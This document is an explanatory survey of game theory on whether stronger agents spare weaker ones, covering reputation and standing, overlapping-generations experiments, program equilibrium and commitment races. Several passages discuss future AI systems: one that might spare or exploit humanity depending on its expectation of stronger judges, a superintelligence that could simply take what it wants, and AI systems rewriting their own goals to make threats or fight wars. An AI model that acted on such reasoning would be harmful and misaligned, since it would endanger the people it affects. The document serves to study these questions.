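Suppose B takes from A. Under the rule, C should punish B by taking from it, which gains C 1 unit. But D will see that C took and will take from C in turn, so C loses 2r units on average by punishing B. If r is greater than one half, C does better by sparing B, and B can foresee this and take from A safely. If r is less than one half, C would punish B, but the threat would be too weak to stop B. The rule is subgame perfect only when r is exactly one half. Some versions merely permit C to take from B, but C would not want to.

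In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) explain the same flaw in *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of copying the previous player's move. A player who copies a defection only encourages the next player to defect too.

Judges can repair the rule by taking account of *standing*, which means they do not blame an agent for punishing a rule-breaker. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by taking from another agent in good standing. The table shows what C gains by taking from B and what C can expect to lose later.

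| What B did to A | C's gain from taking | C's expected loss if D looks only at C's act | C's expected loss if D considers standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spared it | 1 | 2r | 2r |
| Took from it | 1 | 2r | 0 |

With standing, C is willing to punish B because it gains 1 unit by doing so and loses nothing. C still spares an agent in good standing as long as r is at least one half, so the revised rule is subgame perfect for all such r.

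But standing requires a longer record. Suppose D sees that the last two agents both took. If the agent before them spared someone, the first did wrong and the second justly punished it. If that agent instead robbed someone in good standing, the first justly punished it and the second did wrong. To judge the latest agent, D has to trace the record back to the last one that spared someone. An error early in a run of takings can reverse the verdict on every later agent in the run.

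Researchers have studied the same problem in *indirect reciprocity*, where people help those who have helped others. In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled players whose public score rose when they helped and fell when they refused to help. Refusing to help a selfish player also lowered a player's score, so punishing selfishness harmed the punisher there too. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later compared thousands of ways of assigning good and bad reputations and found eight that sustained cooperation especially well. Under all eight, a player with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help a player with a bad one.

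This work also suggests a way to shorten the record. If everyone trusts a public label marking each agent as good or bad, D needs to know only what C did and B's label at the time. Among people who live together, gossip can keep such labels up to date. But in a chain of civilizations, somebody would have to survive each conquest and report it to the next conqueror, who would have to believe them.

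A *grim trigger* is a cruder rule that is easier to apply. Everyone spares the weaker agent until somebody takes, and from then on everyone takes. This is subgame perfect because, after the first theft, nobody can expect mercy whatever they do. But one theft anywhere in the chain ends all kindness after it, and in any chain that includes the Athenians at Melos, that theft has already happened. An agent that had never harmed anyone would suffer for what a stranger did long before.

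### Pensions and generations

Economists have long studied a similar chain, in which young workers support the old and hope that people not yet born will one day support them. The old can't repay the young, just as A can't repay B. *Overlapping generations* models describe this situation, with each generation still alive when the next one arrives. According to Offerman and colleagues, Samuelson introduced these models in 1958, and Hammond showed in 1975 that such a pension scheme can be an equilibrium if each generation's support depends on what earlier ones did. Like the supporters of the chain argument, Hammond thought people would settle on this equilibrium because it was in their own interest.

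Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a more general result for organizations run by a succession of people with finite lives. If their lives and the periods in which they overlap are long enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that benefits them all, because they have time to reward and punish one another. They can even wait until an offender has died to reward those who carried out the punishment, so that the offender doesn't share in the reward. A civilization that meets each of its neighbours only once has much less time for such rewards and punishments.

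Newcomers must also know enough about the past. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on what they know rule out support between generations when everyone uses *pure strategies*, always making the same choice in the same situation. Support can return if people use *mixed strategies*, leaving some choices to chance. But this fails if each person's payoffs vary slightly at random, and then the only reasonable outcome is that nobody supports anyone.

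The running game shows why random punishment works at first and then fails. Suppose every agent is sure to meet a stronger one, which sees only how that agent treated the one below it. Everyone spares those who were kind and tosses a coin to decide whether to take from those who were not. An agent that takes then gains 1 unit but has a 50% chance of losing 2, so it is indifferent between taking and sparing and is willing to toss the coin as the rule requires.

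If each agent is privately a little more or less compassionate than the others expect, C is no longer indifferent, and its choice depends on its own compassion. C has no reason to consider how B treated A, because that affects neither C's payoffs nor how D will treat C. B can therefore expect the same treatment from C whatever it does to A, so B takes from A unless its own compassion stops it.

*An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (Yoon, 2001) likewise found that players in certain kinds of games can't sustain cooperation if newcomers see only recent history. These results are a serious problem for the chain argument. A powerful civilization that has just discovered a weaker one is a newcomer, and may know little about how the weaker one treated others and even less about whether those it harmed deserved it.

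Kandori and Obayashi (2014), in *On the Mechanics of Human Cooperation*, studied a community union whose structure closely resembles an overlapping generations game. Its members can observe very little of one another's conduct, yet the union has resolved about 3,000 labour disputes. The researchers identified a simple code of conduct that could explain this cooperation as an equilibrium, although the founders set up the union without knowing what would keep people cooperating. One successful union isn't evidence of how many similar groups failed, but it shows that people can cooperate despite limited information.

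### Experiments with chains of players

Offerman and colleagues tested a simple version of the chain with 77 participants at Tilburg University. Players moved in sequence, and each chose once whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating helped the previous player. After each choice there was a 90% chance that another player would follow, and everyone could see all the earlier choices. The table gives a player's earnings in guilders, which depended on their own choice and the next player's.

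| Player's own choice | Next player cooperates | Next player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 15 |
| Defect | 70 | 30 |

A player gained 15 or 20 guilders by defecting, while the next player's cooperation was worth 35 or 40. The ratio is close to that in the running game, where taking gains 1 unit and receiving mercy later is worth 2.

Without advice, players cooperated in only 5 of 31 choices. In a second group, an earlier participant recommended using a grim trigger and explained why everyone would benefit if everyone followed it. This group cooperated in 11 of 30 choices, an improvement that was only marginally significant.

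The second group did respond to the record, cooperating 60% of the time after a cooperative choice and 29% after a defection. But cooperators still earned less, averaging 36 guilders compared with 42.50 for defectors. Because players forgave so many defections, they would have had to reward cooperation about 76% of the time to make it pay. The difference of 31 percentage points would also be too small in the running game, where an agent's record must change its chance of mercy by at least 50 points.

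Before playing, the participants also wrote down complete strategies. Without advice, 28 of 39 chose always to defect, and only 2 made their cooperation depend on earlier choices in the way the theory requires. With advice, 20 of 38 made their cooperation conditional in this way, but 16 still planned always to defect. The published version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), is more pessimistic and concludes that most participants kept to safe strategies that ignored earlier choices, even after receiving the advice.

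When Offerman and colleagues ran the written strategies against one another in a million random orders, the advice reduced cooperation in the long run. Cooperation stayed at around 18% among strategies written without advice. Among strategies written with advice, it began at 37% and fell to 7%, because each unconditional defector set off the grim triggers of later players. A chain of civilizations that relied on a grim trigger would have the same problem if even a few of its members were ruthless.

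Some participants were reluctant to punish. Five who had written down the grim trigger cooperated in the game when they should have defected under their own strategy. Two others, one from each group, came up with a form of standing on their own, planning to defect against defectors but not against those who had punished a defector. People can evidently discover this better rule, though very few participants did.

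Another experiment, reported in *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments*, found more generosity, with players giving fairly large amounts to other generations even after gaining experience. But they gave about as much when later players could not monitor them, and later players showed only weak signs of rewarding earlier generosity. A similar experiment by van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1998), *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment*, used a finite game in which, as Offerman and colleagues point out, cooperation was not strictly an equilibrium. Generosity that does not depend on monitoring is good for the weak, but it is better evidence for Hume's view that they depend on compassion than for the chain argument.

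### When the players are unequal

The students in these experiments had similar power, and each could affect only one other person. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, modelled what happens when unequal partners meet repeatedly and can repay each other directly. Each partner can pay a cost, c, to help the other. A strong partner's help is worth (1 + α)b and a weak partner's is worth (1 − α)b, where b is the benefit between equals and α measures the inequality. Cooperation is stable only if the chance of meeting again, w, satisfies

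w > c / ((1 − α)b).

If b is 1 and c is 0.4, equal partners can cooperate when their chance of meeting again is above 40%. When α is 0.5, the chance must be above 80%. Once α reaches 0.6, no chance is high enough, because the strong partner gains no more from the weak one's help than it gives up to earn that help.

In a second version, each individual was strong in some meetings and weak in others, as Seneca warned his readers they might be. One strategy cooperated with equals and stronger partners but exploited weaker ones. It did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where strategies that ignored power did better, but it did well in the *snowdrift game* when partners were unlikely to meet again. Two people are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to dig but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. A weaker partner who expects no help therefore digs, and the stronger one gets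 out without digging. The Athenians wanted Melos to reason in much the same way and submit.

Individuals in that model have no information about how their partners have treated others, so a rule of judging the strong by their treatment of the weak could not develop. A simple computer simulation adds reputation. Its players repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which their points are also their power, which changes the payoffs. Players who run out of points die. A player that defects first against a non-aggressor becomes an aggressor. This rule is a form of standing, because attacking an aggressor doesn't count against the attacker.

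The most dangerous strategy, Opportunist, exploits weaker players and plays tit-for-tat with the rest. In some runs, a single Opportunist outlived everyone else. But given enough rounds, the cooperative strategies won if some players used Avenger, a strategy of never forgiving a defection and also retaliating against aggressors that have harmed other players. A milder strategy that merely opened with a defection against aggressors did not guarantee this result.

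In a typical run with 60 cooperative players and 90 others, about 15 of the cooperative players survived to round 200, compared with less than 1% of the others. When 50 Avengers faced 50 Opportunists, half of the Avengers survived on average and none of the Opportunists did. In another version, players formed alliances, and half the time they mistook the victim of a first attack for the attacker. Opportunists then won slightly more often, but the cooperative alliance still usually won.

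These results show that third-party punishment can protect the weak, but the simulation leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The Avengers follow a fixed strategy, so they punish aggressors without considering whether it is worth it. There are also enough of them to defeat an Opportunist together, even one stronger than any single Avenger. They could not deter an agent stronger than all the others combined.

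### An agent with no master

Seneca's imagined reader was probably wrong to feel safe, because even kings in the ancient world could become captives. But some agent may really be the strongest there will ever be, and if it knows this, it has no reason to follow the rule.

The problem can spread down the chain. Suppose everyone knows that Z is the strongest agent and will take from Y no matter what Y has done. Y then gains nothing by sparing X. X can foresee this, so it gains nothing by sparing W, and so on down to B. Z will take even if it thinks it has a 40% chance of meeting a stronger rule-follower, because that is below the threshold of one half.

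The chain can hold if no agent knows how near the top it is. Offerman and colleagues arranged this in their experiment by giving players the same chance of a successor at every point in the sequence. Real agents can learn more about their position. One that has explored for a long time without finding an equal has reason to lower its estimate of r. The argument therefore protects the weak best against agents of middling strength and least against the strongest, which they have most reason to fear.

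Supporters have applied the argument to future AI systems, which might become stronger than humanity but still be weaker than AI systems built elsewhere. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so other civilizations could have had a long head start. A new AI system could not easily rule out meeting one of their AI systems in the next few billion years, and such a meeting might be fatal. The new system might also suspect that someone was already testing its kindness in a simulation.

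But people have found no sign of any such civilization. One explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would make r small. Supporters answer that an AI system would then also give up little by sparing the weak, because there would be so few of them. This reply is fair if the system mainly wants to survive. If it wants as much as possible of everything, a small chance of meeting such a civilization in the distant future gives it little reason to give up resources now.

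Some supporters suggest designing AI systems to assume that they will meet someone stronger. A system that reasoned well might revise this assumption if the evidence went against it. Developers who could make the assumption permanent might also be able to make the system value kindness for its own sake. That would be more reliable because the system's kindness would not depend on fear of being judged.

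### Deciding who counts

Even an agent that expects to be judged by a stronger one may think that weaker creatures don't matter. People rarely think they owe mosquitoes the restraint they would want from a superior species. If every agent decides that only creatures at its own level or above matter, the rule protects nobody, because an agent that dismisses weaker creatures can be dismissed just as easily by a stronger one.

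B's choice depends on which creatures C counts as agents. Suppose B thinks there is a 70% chance that C will know its record and follow the rule, but only a 60% chance that such a C would count A as an agent. The chance that sparing A will save B is then 42%, so B takes from A. If B is unsure which creatures C counts, it has some reason to spare more kinds of creature, but the losses add up quickly. If B must spare two weaker neighbours to keep its good standing, it gives up 2 units to avoid a loss of 2, so it must be certain that C will judge it. With three neighbours, even certainty would not be enough.

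Supporters reply that an agent should expect others to reason as it does. An AI system that cared only about agents more capable than humans should expect a stronger system to set a higher threshold, perhaps above the first system's abilities. But strong agents could agree on a threshold that suits them, and the weak would have no say in the choice. They might spare only civilizations that can travel between stars. Each strong agent would then have a reason to respect the others, as under Seneca's rule, while everyone below the threshold would remain unprotected.

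A lower threshold might not help humans either. If a judge counts farm animals as agents, it may find that humans have taken far more from them than humans needed. Humans would then be in bad standing, and a stronger agent could take from them without damaging its own record. Several of the best-performing reputation rules in models of indirect reciprocity let offenders recover their standing by helping someone who deserves it. Under such a rule, people would have a reason to treat animals better before meeting anyone stronger, as long as the judge could tell a lasting change from a late attempt to escape punishment.

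## Commitments that the other side can read

The rule of judging agents by how they treated the weak depends on records, which may be missing or wrong. An agent that could inspect how another makes decisions would not need a record, because it could see what the other would do. People can only guess at each other's intentions, but a computer program can take another program's code as input, examine it and even run it. If a program's code commits it to cooperate on condition that the other side does too, the other side can read that commitment before it acts.

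### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier assumes that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge whether they are disposed to cooperate better than by guessing but not with certainty. He compares *constrained maximizers*, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, even when cheating would pay, with *straightforward maximizers*, who cheat whenever it pays. Constrained maximizers would do better if everyone's disposition were visible, because only they would find willing partners, but worse if nobody's were.

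The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, shows how readable people must be. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a cheat for a cooperator. Compared with mutual defection, a constrained maximizer gains 1 with probability rp and loses 1 with probability (1 − r)q. A cheat gains 2 with probability rq. The constrained disposition therefore pays when

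p/q > 1 + 1/r.

Constrained people must recognize each other more than three times as often as they fall for a cheat if they make up half the population, and more than 11 times as often if they make up only a tenth. The disposition is therefore least likely to benefit people where few others share it. Gauthier also accepted, much as Hume did, that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves out animals and others with nothing to offer.

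### Programs that compare themselves

Programs can be completely transparent. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers games in which each player submits a program and a computer runs them all. Each program can read the others as text, so a player in the prisoner's dilemma can submit one that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who switches to any other program will face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Such a pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. It doesn't require the players to meet again or have a court to enforce their agreement, as long as neither can change their program once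 the other side has read it.

Tennenholtz also proves that program equilibria can produce every achievable outcome that is *individually rational*, and no others. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least as much as that player could still get when all the others tried to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. To produce such an outcome, all the players submit the same program, which plays its part if the submitted programs match and punishes any player whose program differs.

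In the running example, the stronger agent can always get 3 by taking, so readable programs can support any payment between 1 and 2. They solve the problem of trust but don't determine how the agents divide the gains. They also don't protect Hume's powerless creatures, because the stronger agent gets less than 3 by sparing a creature that cannot pay.

### Avoiding circular promises

Conditional promises can contradict each other. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) describes two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma who each promise to match the other have the opposite problem, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their promises.

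Kalai and colleagues avoid these circles by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on its final action. A shop could post a price along with a rule for responding to its competitor's posted price. The two advertisements would then determine both final prices. They also describe a divorcing couple who can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive with everyone else. If the couple's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is each spouse's best choice whatever the other does, so both hire one and the lawyers cooperate.

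Some fair outcomes also require the players to share a random choice. Suppose two firms are considering a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two that enter together earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If each decides at random on its own, the best they can do is enter with probability 5/9, which earns each about 2.8 on average. If a single coin toss decides which one enters, each earns 5 on average. Neither firm has to trust the other to toss the coin. Each can submit a number between 0 and 1, and a rule fixed in advance adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The first firm enters if the result is below 0.5, and the second enters otherwise. If one firm submits 0.71 and the other 0.54, the sum is 1.25, so the result is 0.25 and the first firm enters. As long as one firm picks its number evenly at random, the other cannot influence the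 odds.

Using this kind of lottery, Kalai and colleagues prove the *commitment folk theorem* for two players. Every individually rational outcome, including those that need a shared lottery, can be an equilibrium of a game in which players may make conditional commitments before they act. The commitments are voluntary, because either player can decline to make one and play the original game.

### Cooperation by proof

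Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, design a program called FairBot that looks at what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, this seems circular, because what each can prove depends on what the other can prove. *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic, breaks the circle. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove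 it, then the system can prove the statement. Here is how that leads two FairBots, F and G, to cooperate:

1. By design, F cooperates if there is a proof that G cooperates, and G cooperates if there is a proof that F does.
2. A proof that both cooperate would also prove that each of them does.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both cooperate.
4. The formal system can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each program finds the proof it needs.

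This assumes that the formal system proves only true statements, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states in a similar derivation. The outcome also depends on which proof the programs look for. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium, explains in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. So two programs that each defect if they can prove the other will defect, and cooperate otherwise, both end up defecting.

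FairBots written in different programming languages can still cooperate. Critch showed that they can also do so with limited computing power, by checking only proofs up to a certain length. The two sides can have different limits as long as both are high enough. A weaker agent therefore needs enough computing power to find the proof, but it doesn't need to match the stronger agent's.

But in practice, it may be impossible to prove much about a complicated program. Barasz and colleagues call their setup artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and computations that may be impossibly long. They present their theorems as evidence that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

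### Should a program exploit the unconditionally kind?

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They compare the program that always cooperates to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker, but almost certainly won't. Nobody thinks they should infect their friends with the virus in return.

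The improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits any program that cooperates unconditionally. A weaker agent with nothing to withhold would be in the virus's position, and a stronger agent that reasoned like PrudentBot would exploit it.

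Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise, because someone may be using them as a test. A player could submit an unconditional cooperator with probability h and otherwise submit a checker, which cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. Exploitation then earns 3h + (1 − h) on average, while cooperation earns 2, so exploitation is better only when h is above one half. Like the argument about the chain of civilizations, this one fails if the strong agent thinks it is unlikely to be tested.

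### A program that runs its opponent

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. If both programs try this, neither ever finishes, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability without running the opponent. The rest of the time, it does whatever the opponent would do against it. The version below is similar to the Python code in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, with the probability set to 10%.

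```
def fair(opponent):
    if random() < 0.1:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(fair)
```

Here `random()` draws a number between 0 and 1. Suppose both players submit this program. The first player's run might go like this:

| Step | Program running | Number drawn | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player's program | 0.62 | It runs the second player's program |
| 2 | Simulation of the second player's program | 0.35 | It runs the first player's program |
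| 3 | Simulation of the first player's program | 0.04 | It cooperates |

The simulation in step 2 copies the result of step 3. The first player's real program then copies the result of step 2, so it cooperates. The second player's program goes through a separate run, which also ends in cooperation. A run takes 10 steps on average, and about one in 200 takes more than 50.

A player who submits a program that always defects gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average, because the fair program cooperates with it 10% of the time. Mutual cooperation would have given the player 2. The fair program gets 0.9 on average, only 0.1 less than if it had defected too. Lowering the probability to 1% would reduce this loss to 0.01 but lengthen the average run to 100 steps.

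Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The small chance of unconditional cooperation corresponds to the friendly first move, and the simulation corresponds to the previous round. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that the program also cooperates with some proof-based programs, so two agents can cooperate without having agreed on a method. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation would be returned, and the proof is easy to find because the simulating program copies whatever it does.

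*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the idea to a much wider range of outcomes. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can reach all the outcomes in a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's. The paper also proves that without a shared source, simulation cannot achieve everything that comparing code can.

### When only the stronger side can read

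A strong agent may have enough computing power to simulate a weak one that cannot simulate it in return. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other.

In the running game, suppose the weaker agent promises to pay 1.5 units after the stronger one spares it. The stronger agent can pay c to simulate the weaker one, learn whether it will keep its promise, and then decide whether to spare it. Each cell lists the stronger agent's payoff, then the weaker agent's.

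| Stronger agent's choice | Weaker agent would pay | Weaker agent would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Take without looking | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Spare without looking | 3.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |
| Simulate, then decide | 3.5 − c, 0.5 | 3 − c, 0 |

If simulation is free, the stronger agent loses nothing by always using it. A weaker agent that would cheat gets 0, so it does better by really intending to pay. The two then end with 3.5 and 0.5, as they would with a good hostage.

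If simulating lowers the stronger agent's payoff by c, it won't simulate when it is sure the weaker one is honest, and the weaker one can then cheat. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. The weaker agent pays with probability 1 − c, which makes the stronger agent indifferent between simulating and trusting. The stronger agent simulates three quarters of the time, which makes the weaker one indifferent between paying and cheating. If c is 0.1, the stronger agent gets 3.35 on average and the weaker one 0.5, so both do better than when the stronger one takes. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer construct an equilibrium with the same kind of balance.

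A readable commitment works only if c, the effort of reading it, is below one third. Above that, the stronger agent does better by taking without looking, so the weaker agent should make itself easy to read, perhaps by using a very simple decision rule. Even a low c doesn't guarantee a deal. If the stronger agent expects every weaker agent to cheat, it won't look, and then the weaker agent has no reason to be honest.

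Reading the weaker agent's code also doesn't commit the stronger agent to leaving it alone. In this example, the weaker agent pays only after it has been left alone, so it doesn't have to read anyone's code. If it had to pay in advance, it would need to read the stronger agent's code, or have a court or some other protection against being robbed after paying.

### What a readable agent gives away

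Being readable helps a weaker agent when only distrust prevents a deal, but it can hurt when the agent depends on keeping a secret. Suppose the weaker agent's program would agree to any payment below 2 units. A stronger agent could discover this by simulating the program's response to different demands, then ask for 1.9. If the program instead refused to pay more than 1.1, the stronger agent would have to choose between getting 3.1 with a deal and 3 without one. Filan and Oesterheld compare one-way transparency to a game in which one player moves first and the other responds. The readable agent moves first, which is an advantage only if it chose its program with the reader in mind.

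Hiding places are another kind of secret. Suppose the weaker agent can grow an extra crop worth 1 unit, with effort it values at 0.4, and hide it in one of two barns. The stronger agent has time to search only one. If it has to guess, the weaker agent keeps the crop half the time and gains 0.1 on average, while the stronger one gains 0.5. If the stronger agent can predict the choice of barn, it always finds the crop, so the weaker agent doesn't grow it and both are worse off. The weaker agent could protect itself by choosing the barn with a coin toss that the simulation can't reproduce.

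In general, no simple test can separate the cases where simulation helps from those where it harms. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it is computationally hard to determine whether simulation would allow an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

Sun and colleagues point out that blockchain operators, who can profit from seeing other people's transactions first, already use one-sided simulation and can repeat it as often as they like. The researchers also describe experiments in which software agents learned to propose contracts that left their partners almost none of the gains from cooperating. An agent that benefits from others knowing its commitment may also benefit from not learning theirs. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents might attack a communication network to block rival commitments.

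### Revealing only what a deal requires

A weaker agent may want to reveal one fact without revealing everything. Suppose its harvest is sometimes 2 units and sometimes only 1.2, and the stronger agent can't tell which. Seizing the harvest wastes half of it, as before, so the stronger agent would gain 1 unit from a good harvest and 0.6 from a poor one. Both agents would prefer a rule that the weaker one hands over three quarters of its harvest, which is 1.5 units from a good harvest and 0.9 from a poor one.

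But an agent with a good harvest would claim to have a poor one. The stronger agent could accept 0.9 from everyone, or insist on 1.5 and seize the harvest of anyone who can't pay. Insisting gives it more on average if the chance of a good harvest is above one third. The agent with a poor harvest then loses everything, and the stronger agent gets 0.6 from it instead of 0.9.

Di Giovanni and Clifton observe in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that earlier work on readable programs neglected the inefficiencies that private information causes. They let agents commit to revealing information only on certain conditions. In the example, the weaker agent's program could open its barn to inspection only if the stronger agent's program would charge three quarters of whatever it found. An honest agent with a poor harvest would then keep 0.3.

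A similar device might have helped before the Russo-Japanese War, when Japan could not prove its strength without giving away its plans. But each side would have to be able to read the other's conditions. If only the stronger agent can read them, the weaker one doesn't know whether revealing information will get it fair terms or make it easier to rob.

### Changing oneself to earn trust

If others can read an agent's goals, the agent may gain by changing them. Parfit's motorist would have got home if he had become someone who keeps promises even when keeping them leaves him worse off. People find such changes hard, but a program may be able to edit its own code. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that an advanced AI system whose goals others could partly observe might change those goals to become better at cooperating, bargaining and making promises.

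In the running game, the weaker agent could make itself dislike breaking its word as much as losing 2 units. Paying would then leave it with 0.5 and cheating with 0, as if it had posted a hostage worth 2 units. But it would hand nothing over, so the stronger agent would have nothing extra to steal. The change would have to last, since an agent that could restore its old goals after being spared would do so. The stronger agent would also have to know that the code it read was the code the weaker agent would use.

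Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström expected the same motive to apply to threats and to resisting blackmail. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. An agent could make itself stubborn as well as trustworthy, and it would gain most by doing so first.

### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this could lead agents to commit before thinking carefully. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, whatever the history behind it. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve.

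When agents can predict each other, the one that moves first is the one that commits before learning what the other has committed to, largely regardless of which acts earlier in time. Suppose the weaker agent in the running game is too limited to simulate the stronger one, and fixes its offer at 1.1 units. The stronger agent simulates it and accepts, so the weaker agent keeps 0.9 and seems to gain from its ignorance. The stronger agent would have done better to fix its own demand at 1.9 before simulating the weaker one.

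Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, when it knows least. If both do, their commitments may be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each alter themselves to punish bullies severely, but with slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each takes the other for a bully, and they fight an all-out war. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be more prone to this than people, since they could bind themselves permanently by changing their code and might have less reputation to protect. Kokotajlo is not certain the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

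Yudkowsky objects that only a foolish agent would reward someone for committing first. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one insists on $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The second person can agree with a probability slightly below five sixths, so that the first gets slightly less than $5 on average and gains nothing by committing early.

In the running game, a deal creates 1 unit of gains, and an equal split means a payment of 1.5. If the weaker agent insists on paying only 1.1, it claims 0.9 of the gains. The stronger agent should accept with a probability just below 5/9, so that the weaker one gets slightly less than 0.5 on average. The stronger agent gives up only 0.1 when it refuses. The weaker agent can use the same policy against a demand for 1.9, if it can bind itself to refuse nearly half the time and be robbed when it does.

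This policy works against a bully that predicts it and adjusts, but not against one that fixed its demand earlier without considering how others would respond. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair, but they lose something if they don't. If the stronger agent sincerely believes its fair share of the gains is 0.8 and the weaker one thinks it is 0.5, they will fail to agree at least three times in eight. That is much better than Kokotajlo's war, but the weaker agent still gets nothing whenever they fail. Critics add that nobody has turned Yudkowsky's answer for this one game into a general decision theory.

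*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues more boldly that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would face little time pressure, because an agent only has to commit before it reads the other's commitment and can think for as long as it likes until then. Each side would choose a moderate demand, knowing that the other was doing the same, and attach a penalty that grew with any overlap between the demands.

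The essay illustrates this with a pie. Each side demands 51% and commits to two penalties. It destroys anything the other side gets above 49%, plus half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. The first penalty cuts both sides from 50% to 49%. Each is now 2 points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share. This increases both shortfalls and triggers further cuts, until each side has 47%, since 49 − ½(51 − 47) = 47. A small misjudgement therefore wastes 6% of the pie rather than all of it. Without the second penalty, a greedy agent could demand 70% at no risk, because the other side would only cut it back to the 49% it could have had anyway.

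Within days, the essay's author found a possibly fatal flaw. Agents might benefit from making an exception for others that became stubborn before they could know about it. Giving in to them would avoid a fight without encouraging anyone else to imitate them. But if everyone made that exception, agents that committed in ignorance would win after all. Another proposed safeguard is a compulsory delay before commitments take effect, so that each side can see the others' plans and withdraw its own. Agents might then race to make the final decision.

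The author also accepts that a superintelligence facing humanity would not be in a commitment race, because it could ignore people and take what it wanted. Stubbornness can win a weaker agent a larger share of the gains from a deal, but it can't create those gains.

### Tests with software agents

Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to make conditional commitments using the procedure described earlier, in which everyone proposes an action and then accepts or rejects the whole plan. They ran each method ten times. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. Agents trained separately without commitments soon settled on mutual defection. So did agents that could offer each other payments, because they failed to find a contract that both would accept. Adding a mediator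 that tried to maximize everyone's total reward gave the second-best result.

In one version of the training, agents had access to each other's decision rules, and in another they had to estimate the rules from behaviour. Agents came to cooperate in both versions, although less steadily at first in the second. Agents may therefore not need to read each other's code to make conditional commitments, as long as something else enforces the agreement.

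Zhu and colleagues also tested a game in which one player could give up 1 point so that the other gained 2. No single round offered a deal that benefited both, and agents that could commit to only one round at a time earned nothing. When they could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and both gained. In a game where agents contributed to a common fund, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 all agreed on a plan more than 99% of the time. The agents rejected plans from a partner that always proposed to defect. But the players in all these games had equal power.

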